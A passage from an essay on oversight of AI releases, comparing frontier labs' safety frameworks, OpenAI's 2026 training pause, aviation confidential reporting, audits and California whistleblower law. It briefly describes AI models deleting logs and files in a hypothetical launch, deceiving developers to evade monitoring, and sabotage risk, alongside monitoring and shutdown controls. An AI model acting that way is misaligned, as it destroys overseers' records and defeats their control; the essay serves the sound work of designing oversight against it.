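| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | Company leadership briefs the board's safety committee |
| Anthropic, version 3, 2026 | Staff who prepare a "Risk Report" | Chief executive and another senior executive | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in some cases | The Trust receives regular briefings |
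| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who prepare a safety case | A corporate governance body, such as an internal safety council | Nobody named | None described |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Nobody named | None described |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody named | General board oversight and internal audit |
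| xAI, August 2025 | "Risk owners" for particular risks | Nobody named | Nobody named | None described |

None of the six frameworks gives a veto to a safety team below executive level. But these documents change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to deploy it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group is expected to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. The board may reverse a decision, but company leadership briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on major releases, according to OpenAI's announcement making the committee independent.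 By the Columbia board's standard, the group is an adviser whose members are appointed by the people they advise. However, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so it would be hard for leadership to overrule the group in complete secrecy.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the same rules on who decides. It adds that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes.

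Anthropic has given some decisions to people further from management, but it has also weakened the rule they would enforce. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever competitors did. Version 3 of the policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

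In return, some decisions need more approval. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that if Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that already exists, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The Trust is a separate body that elects members of Anthropic's board. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave it the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

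In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi counts the vetoes held by the chief executive, another senior officer, the board and the Trust among the few commitments that seem to matter. But he points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mainly have to trust the company. A veto is worth less without a fixed standard for when to use it.

### OpenAI's new safety requirements

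OpenAI's framework does contain one such standard. If a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule faced its first serious test in August 2026. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had slowed its work after one of its models was involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and after early evidence that another model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It paused part of its training for two weeks. It also put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

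OpenAI then added several requirements:

- In August, it made a new kind of monitoring compulsory whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its most capable models. Constantin reports that the system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost.
- In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no such training run at the frontier should continue without structured safety documentation. The company was still working on a framework for this.
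- In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives some details: training takes place without internet access, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

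Six days after the November post, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The spokesperson didn't list them, but they probably include some of these measures. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. New monitoring does little to address that fear if the same executives decide what happens after an alert.

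An automatic stop has one clear advantage over a human veto, because nobody has to report the problem or win an argument first. But OpenAI's leadership still controls the rules. In August, as its models were approaching the framework's limits, the company announced that it was rewriting the whole framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the changes include stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards, so the rewrite may well make the rules stricter. In September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first Critical model, the company was still citing the April 2025 framework, under which the chief executive decides.

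### What independent raters found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

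Scores for independent oversight were particularly low. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25 per cent because they mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The raters also criticised companies for often leaving it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and for using phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development.

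Low scores on governance are harder to excuse than low scores on risk analysis, because measuring AI risks is a new and difficult science. A company that copied the best governance practices already found in any of the twelve frameworks would score 75 per cent on governance, compared with a median of 20 per cent. For risk analysis, the figures were 39 and 17 per cent.

These ratings assess documents, though, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match what companies do. A zero for audit means the framework gives auditors no clear role, but the company may still have auditors, as large listed companies usually do for their finances. The ratings also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's changes later that year.

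### What the EU Code asks for

Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice makes part of this position a formal expectation. Under the division of responsibilities described earlier, anyone responsible for providing assurance should report to the board or another independent body, with support from an internal audit function or its equivalent and, where appropriate, outside reviewers.

The commitment also covers risk culture. The Code lists signs of a healthy one, including leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions about risk, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and enough independence for people who assess risks to judge them without bias. Another sign is anonymous surveys in which staff report that they feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to. Such surveys could provide some of the missing direct evidence on whether product staff hold information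 back, especially if a company ran them before and after giving its safety team more power.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign. Under Commitment 8, signatories agree to have somebody outside the product side watch the risks and somebody else check that work, but nobody gets a right to stop a launch. This arrangement is closer to Schuett's proposal than to the Columbia board's.

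### If a veto invites concealment

Critics reply that a product team will hide information from anyone who can stop its launch. Supporters of a veto accept that the team will be tempted to, but they think the company should make review unavoidable and penalize concealment rather than take the veto away.

Review is hard to avoid if the reviewers decide what falls under it. OpenAI's framework gives them some of this power. It covers significant new features as well as new models, if they make the existing safety reports out of date, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. In the invented launch, adding access to customers' email on Monday could therefore trigger a new review, even if the product manager considered it a small change.

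If a launch needs approval based on evidence, the product team has to supply whatever evidence is missing, whereas it benefits from silence if the launch goes ahead unless somebody objects. This was the Columbia board's point about the burden of proof. It also partly answers the worry that people will avoid tests that might produce bad news, because a team can't get approval by skipping a required test. This helps only if the required tests include the right ones.

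The cost of concealment depends on both the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Suppose that reporting the deleted logs brings a 50 per cent chance of a two-week delay, which is an expected delay of one week. If the team hides them, the safety team finds out with probability q and restarts the review, which takes F weeks. Looking only at delay, hiding the logs doesn't pay if

q × F > 1.

If the safety team relies on rumours and has a 5 per cent chance of discovering concealment, the restarted review has to take more than 20 weeks to deter it. If the team samples the test logs before every launch and has a 50 per cent chance, anything over two weeks is enough. Better detection can therefore replace harsh punishment, which should make honest engineers less afraid of the safety team. Better detection depends on what reviewers may see, which the supporters of access rights discuss.

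Anthropic says that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it will keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by employees. In the invented launch, a system like this would probably find the three bad runs whatever the engineer decided to do, but not her unwritten doubt about the standard tests. A safety team with a veto can require the product team to state its doubts before approval and treat a false statement as a serious breach, but it would be very hard to prove that the engineer had the doubt at the time.

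## The case for keeping incident reporting apart from discipline

Some people would let the safety team keep its veto but change who first receives reports of errors and near misses. The reports would go to someone who cannot punish the reporter and who withholds her name from anyone who can. Such a channel is confidential but not anonymous, because the recipient knows who she is and can call her with questions.

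Keeping incident reporting apart from discipline might help in cases like the near miss in the hypothetical launch. Suppose the engineer had accidentally given the model access to the colleague's folder it tried to delete. The safety team would need to know what the model did, but she couldn't report it without revealing her own mistake.

Most of the evidence on this arrangement comes from aviation, which has used it for about fifty years.

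### One report's route through NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, another airline's crew had also misunderstood the air traffic control instruction and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own crews, but the warning never reached other airlines. *Secret is safe*, an article from the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, adds that the airline, United, had reported the incident, but the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), didn't know what to do with the information. So even people who weren't deterred by fear of punishment had nowhere useful to send a warning.

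The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it soon decided that people would report more freely to somebody else. In August it agreed that NASA, which has no such powers over pilots, would receive and analyse the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Under them, a pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs too high could report it as follows:

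1. She describes the event on a paper or online form. One part of the form, the identification strip, carries her name and contact details.
2. NASA screens the report. If it described a crime, NASA would send it, with her name, to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it described an accident, NASA would send it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. If it revealed an urgent hazard, NASA would remove the names and pass on the warning.
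3. A NASA analyst may call her for more detail.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. It deletes anything that could identify her or the other people involved, so that an airport may become "ZZZ". Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, explains that NASA then destroys the original report.
5. The remaining text goes into a database that the public can search, and NASA alerts the aviation authorities to hazards it finds.

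The pilot gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use her report, or anything derived from it, to take action against her unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Second, if the FAA learns of her mistake another way, for example from a controller, it can investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. And she must show, with her stamped strip, that she reported to NASA within ten days of the violation or of when she should have noticed it.

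The second protection gives pilots a positive reason to report. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed her error can only gain by filing. NASA (2017) counted more than 1.3 million reports since 1976, and people surely filed some of them more because of this incentive than out of public spirit. The incentive may also bias the database towards mistakes that somebody else could have seen.

In an AI company, the engineer would send her account of the folder to an outside body and keep a receipt. If the safety team later found her mistake in the access logs, she could show the receipt and avoid a penalty. The team could still delay the release until someone had explained the model's behaviour.

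### When the airline hears the report

Once NASA has removed an airline's name from a report, it cannot tell that airline to fix a confusing checklist. Airlines therefore also run their own Aviation Safety Action Programs, which American Airlines pioneered in 1994. A committee with one member each from the company, the employees' union and the FAA reviews every report, and can interview the people involved and recommend retraining.

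Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the members of the committee that reviews reports have to agree on whether to accept a report and what to do about it. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report. The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report is accepted, provided she completes any training the committee sets. The company may not use the report to discipline her, but it may act on information it obtained independently.

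That exception caused trouble. By the end of 2008, more than 70 operators had nearly 170 such programmes, according to *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, *AeroSafety World*. But Delta's pilots had left theirs in December 2006, and the pilots' programmes at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. At Delta, the union objected when the airline gave extra flight tests to pilots who had filed reports. At American, the two sides could not agree on discipline when the airline had learned of an event separately. NBC DFW reported that the union there accused the company of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. Comair's pilots had another reason for caution, because a court had ordered the release of the airline's reports after a 2006 crash that killed 49 people.

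Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) records that Delta agreed to restore its programme in January 2009 and American agreed in March. The lapses would make a good natural experiment if somebody had counted the reports the airlines lost, but AeroSafety World gives no figures. It does cite an estimate by the Foundation and others that about 98 per cent of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. This is a guess by organisations that were campaigning for legal protection. Pilots could still report to NASA while their airline's programme was closed, so some of the information may have survived.

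The episode does show that a reporting system is fragile when it needs everyone's continued agreement. All the parties said they supported the programmes, but four of the programmes still stopped over disagreement about what should happen to someone who admits a mistake.

### Denmark before and after protection

Henning Christensen, a director at Denmark's aviation regulator, explains in *Learning from Incidents* (2007) that freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports in 1997. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

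The second change came in August 2001, when a new law made reporting compulsory and the reports secret, and barred the authorities from prosecuting people on the basis of what they reported. The results appear in Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for the UN's aviation agency, and in GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by a network of airlines, regulators and unions.

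| Type of report | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All reports by air traffic controllers | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year |
| Aircraft coming too close together, reported by controllers | 15 in the previous year | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| Reports of flight operations, mainly by pilots | No figure given | Up by more than 75 per cent |

The rise from 15 to 980 overstates the change in people's willingness to report. The figure of 15 appears for both kinds of controller report, which suggests that almost every earlier report concerned aircraft that came too close. Most of the 980 were therefore probably of kinds that controllers had not reported before. Reports of aircraft coming too close, which can be compared directly, roughly tripled.

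Even that increase can't be credited to protection alone. The law also made failing to report punishable by a fine, and the air traffic service, Naviair, ran briefings and let controllers report from any computer. Compulsion and immunity together may matter more than either one separately, since a duty to report gives people little choice and immunity makes complying less risky.

The halving after 1997 is cleaner evidence that exposure puts people off, because nobody had changed a duty to report. But Christensen adds that airlines reproached the regulator and that accident investigators stopped sending it supplementary information, so the fall may partly reflect damaged relations between organisations. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, cite earlier research that found similar collapses in other confidential systems when courts or others threatened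 to expose the people reporting. They also cite evidence that confidential reports are more candid, which a count of reports would miss. (Hospitals have run comparable experiments, which a later section covers.)

### More reports and fewer accidents

The number of reports depends on how many events occur and what share of them people report, so a rise in reports doesn't by itself show whether flying has become safer or more dangerous. If pilots have 100 close calls in a year and report 20 per cent of them, the regulator receives 20 reports. If close calls then fall to 50 and pilots report 60 per cent, it receives 30 reports, even though close calls have halved.

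Danish figures for runway incursions, where an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway without permission, suggest that a safety campaign can first increase reporting and then reduce incidents. After the regulator ran a campaign in autumn 2002, reported incursions involving private aircraft rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9. The initial rise was probably because pilots became more willing to report. The later fall may have been a real improvement, because the regulator still received about 3,700 reports of all kinds each year, so people had not generally lost interest in reporting, although private pilots may have. The problem also centred on a single airport with a complicated layout, which makes chance and local changes hard to rule out.

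An AI company could measure its reporting rate better than an aviation regulator can, by searching a random sample of logs for near misses and checking how many of them staff had reported. If the search found 40 and staff had reported 10, the reporting rate would be about 25 per cent for events that leave a trace in the logs. The company could then tell whether a rise in reports meant that the model was causing more near misses or that staff were reporting a larger share of them.

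Reports also prevent nothing unless somebody acts on them. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) describes an airline that collected 310 reports in one quarter and identified three safety improvements. Some problems, such as missed checklist items, recurred quarter after quarter. The airlines didn't share their detailed records, so the FAA couldn't look for national patterns. In the earlier formula for stopping a dangerous launch, better reporting raises d, the chance that information arrives, but doesn't change the later steps.

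### Just culture and where protection ends

No system protects everybody who reports. Many aviation organisations decide whom to protect using "just culture", a principle that the psychologist James Reason developed. Under it, people should feel safe reporting honest mistakes and know in advance which behaviour will still be punished. In his foreword to the GAIN guide, Reason calls the older "no-blame culture" an improvement on punishing everyone, but says it ignored people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things and offered no way to tell culpable acts from innocent ones. He reports that organisations which had begun to make this distinction judged only about 10 per cent of the actions that contributed to bad events to be culpable.

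Organisations draw the line in different places:

- New Zealand's aviation regulator put it at recklessness, so that ordinary negligence stayed on the protected side. But in 2004 the country's law still punished carelessness, and the regulator thought that this kept people from reporting.
- The FAA's rules for airline programmes exclude reckless and intentional violations, along with crime, drugs, alcohol and deliberate falsification. The FAA defines recklessness as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it.
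- Alaska Airlines withheld protection from employees who made a "series of errors" that showed a lack of care or judgement, and it counted anything over one as a series. Managers decided each case.
- Naviair's investigators give a controller's name to management if they find gross negligence, substance abuse or declining competence, as SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains. Management may then retrain the controller or remove her from duty, though not as a punishment.

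A controller who loses her post may not care whether her employer meant it as punishment. The American pilots' union made a similar complaint when it refused any process that would label its members "reckless". A rule that depends on such a word gives much power to whoever applies it, and before reporting, employees have to guess how that person will judge their case.

Other critics think the line protects too many people. In January 2006, a mechanic in El Paso died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked to include the accident in their airline's reporting programme, and the programme's committee accepted it. An FAA inspector objected, believing the pilots had intentionally disregarded safety. The Inspector General found that the FAA's representative on the committee had once flown for the airline and had passed the inspector's confidential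 complaint to the company and the union.

The Inspector General wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from these programmes, because federal investigators examine them anyway. The FAA replied that employees might be more candid with a committee they trusted. The Inspector General found that some people treated the programme as an amnesty and resisted even retraining, but he did not want to go back to relying on fines. The FAA agreed to clarify what "intentional disregard for safety" meant.

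In an AI company, someone who accidentally let a model into the wrong folder would be protected, but a manager who ordered the engineer to leave the three bad runs out of the launch file would not. Many cases in between would be harder to judge than in aviation, because pilots have licences and detailed procedures to measure their conduct against, while engineers testing a new kind of model may have no agreed standard of care. For example, it may be unclear whether it was careless to treat 100 clean reruns as an all-clear. A company that wanted people to report would need to answer such questions before an incident, with examples, and preferably let staff help write them.

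### What AI companies have by late 2026

AI has no equivalent of NASA's system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted way of collecting near misses, although other high-risk industries do this routinely. It also cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. An AI company that relied on its monitors alone could therefore miss many incidents.

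The closest equivalents to the aviation systems inside companies are ordinary workplace channels. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an unnamed AI lab where employees report worrying model behaviour on an internal chat platform and staff decide how thoroughly to investigate. The lab also has an anonymous channel for reporting noncompliance. Neither channel works quite like NASA's system, because colleagues can usually see who posted a chat message, and an investigator may have no way to question an anonymous source. A noncompliance channel is also better suited to accusations against other people than to an engineer's account of her own mistake.

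Software engineers also use blameless incident reviews. After a failure, the team reconstructs what happened and looks for causes in its tools and procedures, without blaming anyone. Many engineers at AI companies will know the practice from running online services, but the companies publish little about whether they use it for near misses with models. Such a review would help the engineer only if somebody had already reported the folder and her manager kept what he heard in the meeting out of her performance review.

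In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could prevent a repeat of the TWA case, in which the warning stayed within one airline, but a company can share only what its own staff have told it.

The law covers few near misses. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 goes somewhat further by covering cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The deleted logs might fit the part about deception, since the engineer was running a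 routine test, but it would be hard to show a material rise in catastrophic risk from three runs. Government systems for sharing reports of near misses are also rare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Several works from 2026 propose to fill the gap:

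- *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) wants organisations that use AI to have easy channels for near misses, protected ways to escalate concerns, and routines that turn reports into new tests and policies.
- *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that governments offer protection from liability, or credit for good faith, to firms that disclose near misses.
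- *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to the EU's aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting with just culture and the removal of names, and suggests a similar approach for the AI Act.

Liability protection would shield the company from the state. By itself, it would not help an engineer who fears her own manager. NASA's system, by contrast, protects individuals. A company that could disclose safely might have less reason to discourage its staff from reporting, but a manager who wants to meet a launch date would still have a reason to do so.

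### Who would hold the reports?

The main objection is that AI companies have few independent people to receive the reports. Pilots report to NASA, which neither employs nor regulates them, and the airline committees include a union representative. Most engineers at AI companies have no union, and their managers, lawyers and safety staff all answer to the same executives. At the lab described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches*, the executive-level safety team can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. An engineer might hesitate to tell that team that its decision had caused a near miss. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate institutions, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

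One reply is that the recipient can work for the same employer as the person reporting. At Naviair, a supervisor puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. An AI company could give a similar role to its internal auditors, who report to the board. But Danish law makes it an offence to breach a report's confidentiality, while an AI company could change its own promise of confidentiality at any time. The reports could also be disclosed in a lawsuit, as Comair's were, unless a new law protected them.

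The companies could also have an outside organisation receive the reports. NASA already does this for American railways on behalf of their regulator, and outside organisations help smaller airlines run their programmes. A government AI institute or a university might do it for AI companies. The host would need funding, and staff who understood the models and could protect trade secrets. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should not depend on developers for access or money. A reporting host could avoid depending on them for money, but it would always depend on employees choosing to report.

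Keeping a reporter anonymous would be harder in AI than in aviation. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of many thousands, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. A report about an assistant that gained access to customers' email on Monday would identify the product, and perhaps the engineer, to anyone in the company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends broad categories in place of free text for this reason, which would protect the engineer but discard much of the detail that makes an aviation report useful. A firm promise not to punish is therefore likely to matter more in an AI company than trying to keep names secret.

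Confidential reporting should work better for personal mistakes than for bad test results that threaten a whole team's plans, because neither secrecy nor immunity would protect the release date. If the host passed on an urgent warning about the deleted logs with every name removed, the engineer would keep her job and her bonus, but the safety team could still delay the launch and make her colleagues miss their deadline.

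## The case for access rights and protected reporting instead of goodwill

A confidential channel provides no information until somebody decides to use it. Supporters of access rights and protected reporting think oversight should not depend on such decisions, and some would also have outside auditors check the conclusions of the company's own reviewers.

### What reviewers could learn from records

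Gomez and colleagues work out what an internal auditor could conclude from each of their four categories of information, and what might go wrong if the information leaked.

| Information | What an auditor can judge from it | Danger if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: organisation charts, policies, board minutes | How the company intends to govern risk | Mostly embarrassment |
| Procedural: written procedures, system designs, test methods | Whether a safeguard is well designed | Attackers learn how to get round the safeguard |
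| Operational: interviews, incident records, internal messages | Whether people follow the procedures | Outsiders learn about weaknesses and workarounds |
| Technical: logs, test results, code, model weights | Whether models and safeguards behave as the company says | Stolen weights could enable catastrophic harm |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's safeguards.

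In the invented launch, the organisation chart would show who approves the release, and the launch procedure would show that the fixed list has no test for deleted logs. An auditor who saw only these documents would know about the gap in the review, but would need the test logs to find out that the model had already deleted logs. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of the actual work found that people systematically failed to follow written procedures. They argue that an auditor who can't see operational or technical records should say so and offer only "limited assurance".

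Documents alone can still be useful. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for checking whether outsiders could retrain one of its open models, gpt-oss-120b, to a dangerous level. METR had only descriptions of the method, not the model's weights, but it was able to recommend improvements. A review like this can find flaws in a test's design, but it can't show whether someone left out some of the results.

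Access to logs doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will notice a rare problem. Three of the engineer's 500 test runs went wrong. A reviewer who read 50 of the logs at random would have a 27 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad run, and would have to read 103 for an even chance. A program that searched every run for a deleted log would find all three, but somebody would first have to think to look for deletions. The engineer already knows what to look for, so her help would still save the reviewer a lot of work.

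### Tiers and clean rooms

The most useful records are also the most dangerous to share, so Gomez and colleagues suggest dividing auditors into two tiers. Generalists would read policies, personnel files and financial records on the company's ordinary systems. Technical specialists could also examine weights, security incidents and the results of testers' staged attacks on the model, but only in a clean room, a computing environment with no outside network. The clean room would block copying and screen capture and record everything the specialists did. For a few items, such as encryption keys, they would have to visit a secure room at the company's headquarters.

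A company can also limit how long a reviewer has access and how much the reviewer can extract. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, inspect the normally hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. An internal safety team already works inside the company's security systems, so giving it access should be less risky than giving outsiders access.

Gomez and colleagues concede that wider access creates more opportunities for theft, even with these precautions, and that audits take up the time of the people whose work they examine. In one illustrative plan, an audit of the company's tests for dangerous cyber abilities takes 100 days of work. Even a "rapid" review of an unexpected problem takes six to eight weeks, which is too long if the release is a week away.

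Access also conflicts with independence. In-house auditors can see sensitive material more safely, but outsiders may not believe their conclusions, and auditors who come from the safety team might have to judge controls they helped design. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists and decides what each may see.

Automation could reduce the burden on staff. In continuous auditing, software collects evidence and checks controls all the time, so nobody has to keep asking engineers for logs. But it is expensive to set up, and somebody has to audit the software.

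### Outside auditors

An internal reviewer still works for the company, even with perfect access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent outsiders should verify AI companies' safety claims, using confidential information and covering the whole company as well as individual models.

Supporters of outside audits want to correct two weaknesses in self-assessment. The people who build a model may share the same blind spots and talk one another out of their doubts. Commercial pressure can also push safety teams to narrow a review or sign it off early. An outside auditor doesn't report to the executive who promised the release date, so would find it easier to refuse to sign off.

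The proposal has four levels, which differ in how much the auditor accepts without checking. Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in paperwork | $300,000 to $600,000 |
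| 2, moderate | Months; samples of test logs, records of decisions, wide interviews | Cherry-picked results, practice that differs from policy | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; all models, staff and processes, and internal messages about safety | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Determined and well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year |

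A level 1 auditor would accept most of what the product team said and could easily miss the deleted logs. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and might find the logs. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. By January 2026, when they wrote, a few reviews had reached level 1, including METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if companies and others invested heavily.

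They also warn that a correct audit can soon become misleading. If an auditor had approved the assistant on Friday, the approval would have been less reliable after the assistant gained access to customers' email on Monday. They therefore want findings to state their conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

Companies may show auditors only their good results, so Brundage and colleagues suggest random samples of logs, protected reporting channels for employees and even rewards for whistleblowers. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing material was unfavourable. The product team would then have less reason to hide a record, because hiding it could look as bad as revealing it, but only if the auditor knew that the record should exist.

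Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But those tests were voluntary, and a company that dislikes an auditor's questions can currently decline to invite the auditor back. The frauds at Enron and Wirecard showed a related problem in financial auditing, where auditors can come to depend on fees from a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues want rules on financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and research into other ways to pay auditors.

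### California's rules for whistleblowers

An employee may know something that neither an internal reviewer nor an outside auditor has thought to look for. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) legally protects some employees who report what they know. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

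The strongest protection goes to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, even if the company has broken no law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

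SB 53 probably covers a member of the safety team, but it may not cover the engineer in the hypothetical launch. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law's definition of a covered employee is unclear and that courts may have to settle it. The definition excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models.

The engineer could also turn to California law, which protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If her company's framework promised that launch reviewers would see all known test failures, hiding the three runs would break the law and she could safely report it. If the framework said only that reviewers "may consider" such failures, she probably couldn't. What staff can safely report therefore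 depends partly on how precisely the company writes its promises, so a company that wants to limit such reports has a reason to keep its promises vague.

Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The process works as follows:

1. The employee reports, in good faith, a serious danger of the kind described above or a violation of the Act.
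2. The company tells her each month how its investigation is going and what it has done.
3. At least once a quarter, it shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone whom the report accuses.

This schedule is too slow to stop a launch next week. It better suits a team that executives keep overruling, because the directors would hear about the pattern without relying on those executives' account of it. It might also reduce the number of reports that managers quietly forget.

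If the company punishes a covered employee, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. She can ask a court to stop the punishment while the case continues. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. The threat of damages in a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent. The Institute for Law and AI also warns that companies could often work out who sent an anonymous report, and that the Act doesn't forbid them to try.

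Whoever receives a report also needs to understand it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says that the California attorney general's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert. From 2027, the attorney general must also publish anonymised information each year about the reports reviewed from covered employees. The first release could provide some of the missing evidence on how often AI staff feel they have to go outside their company. Reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, so Californian employees do not face the exposure that preceded the fall in Danish aviation reports after 1997.

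### Europe and Congress

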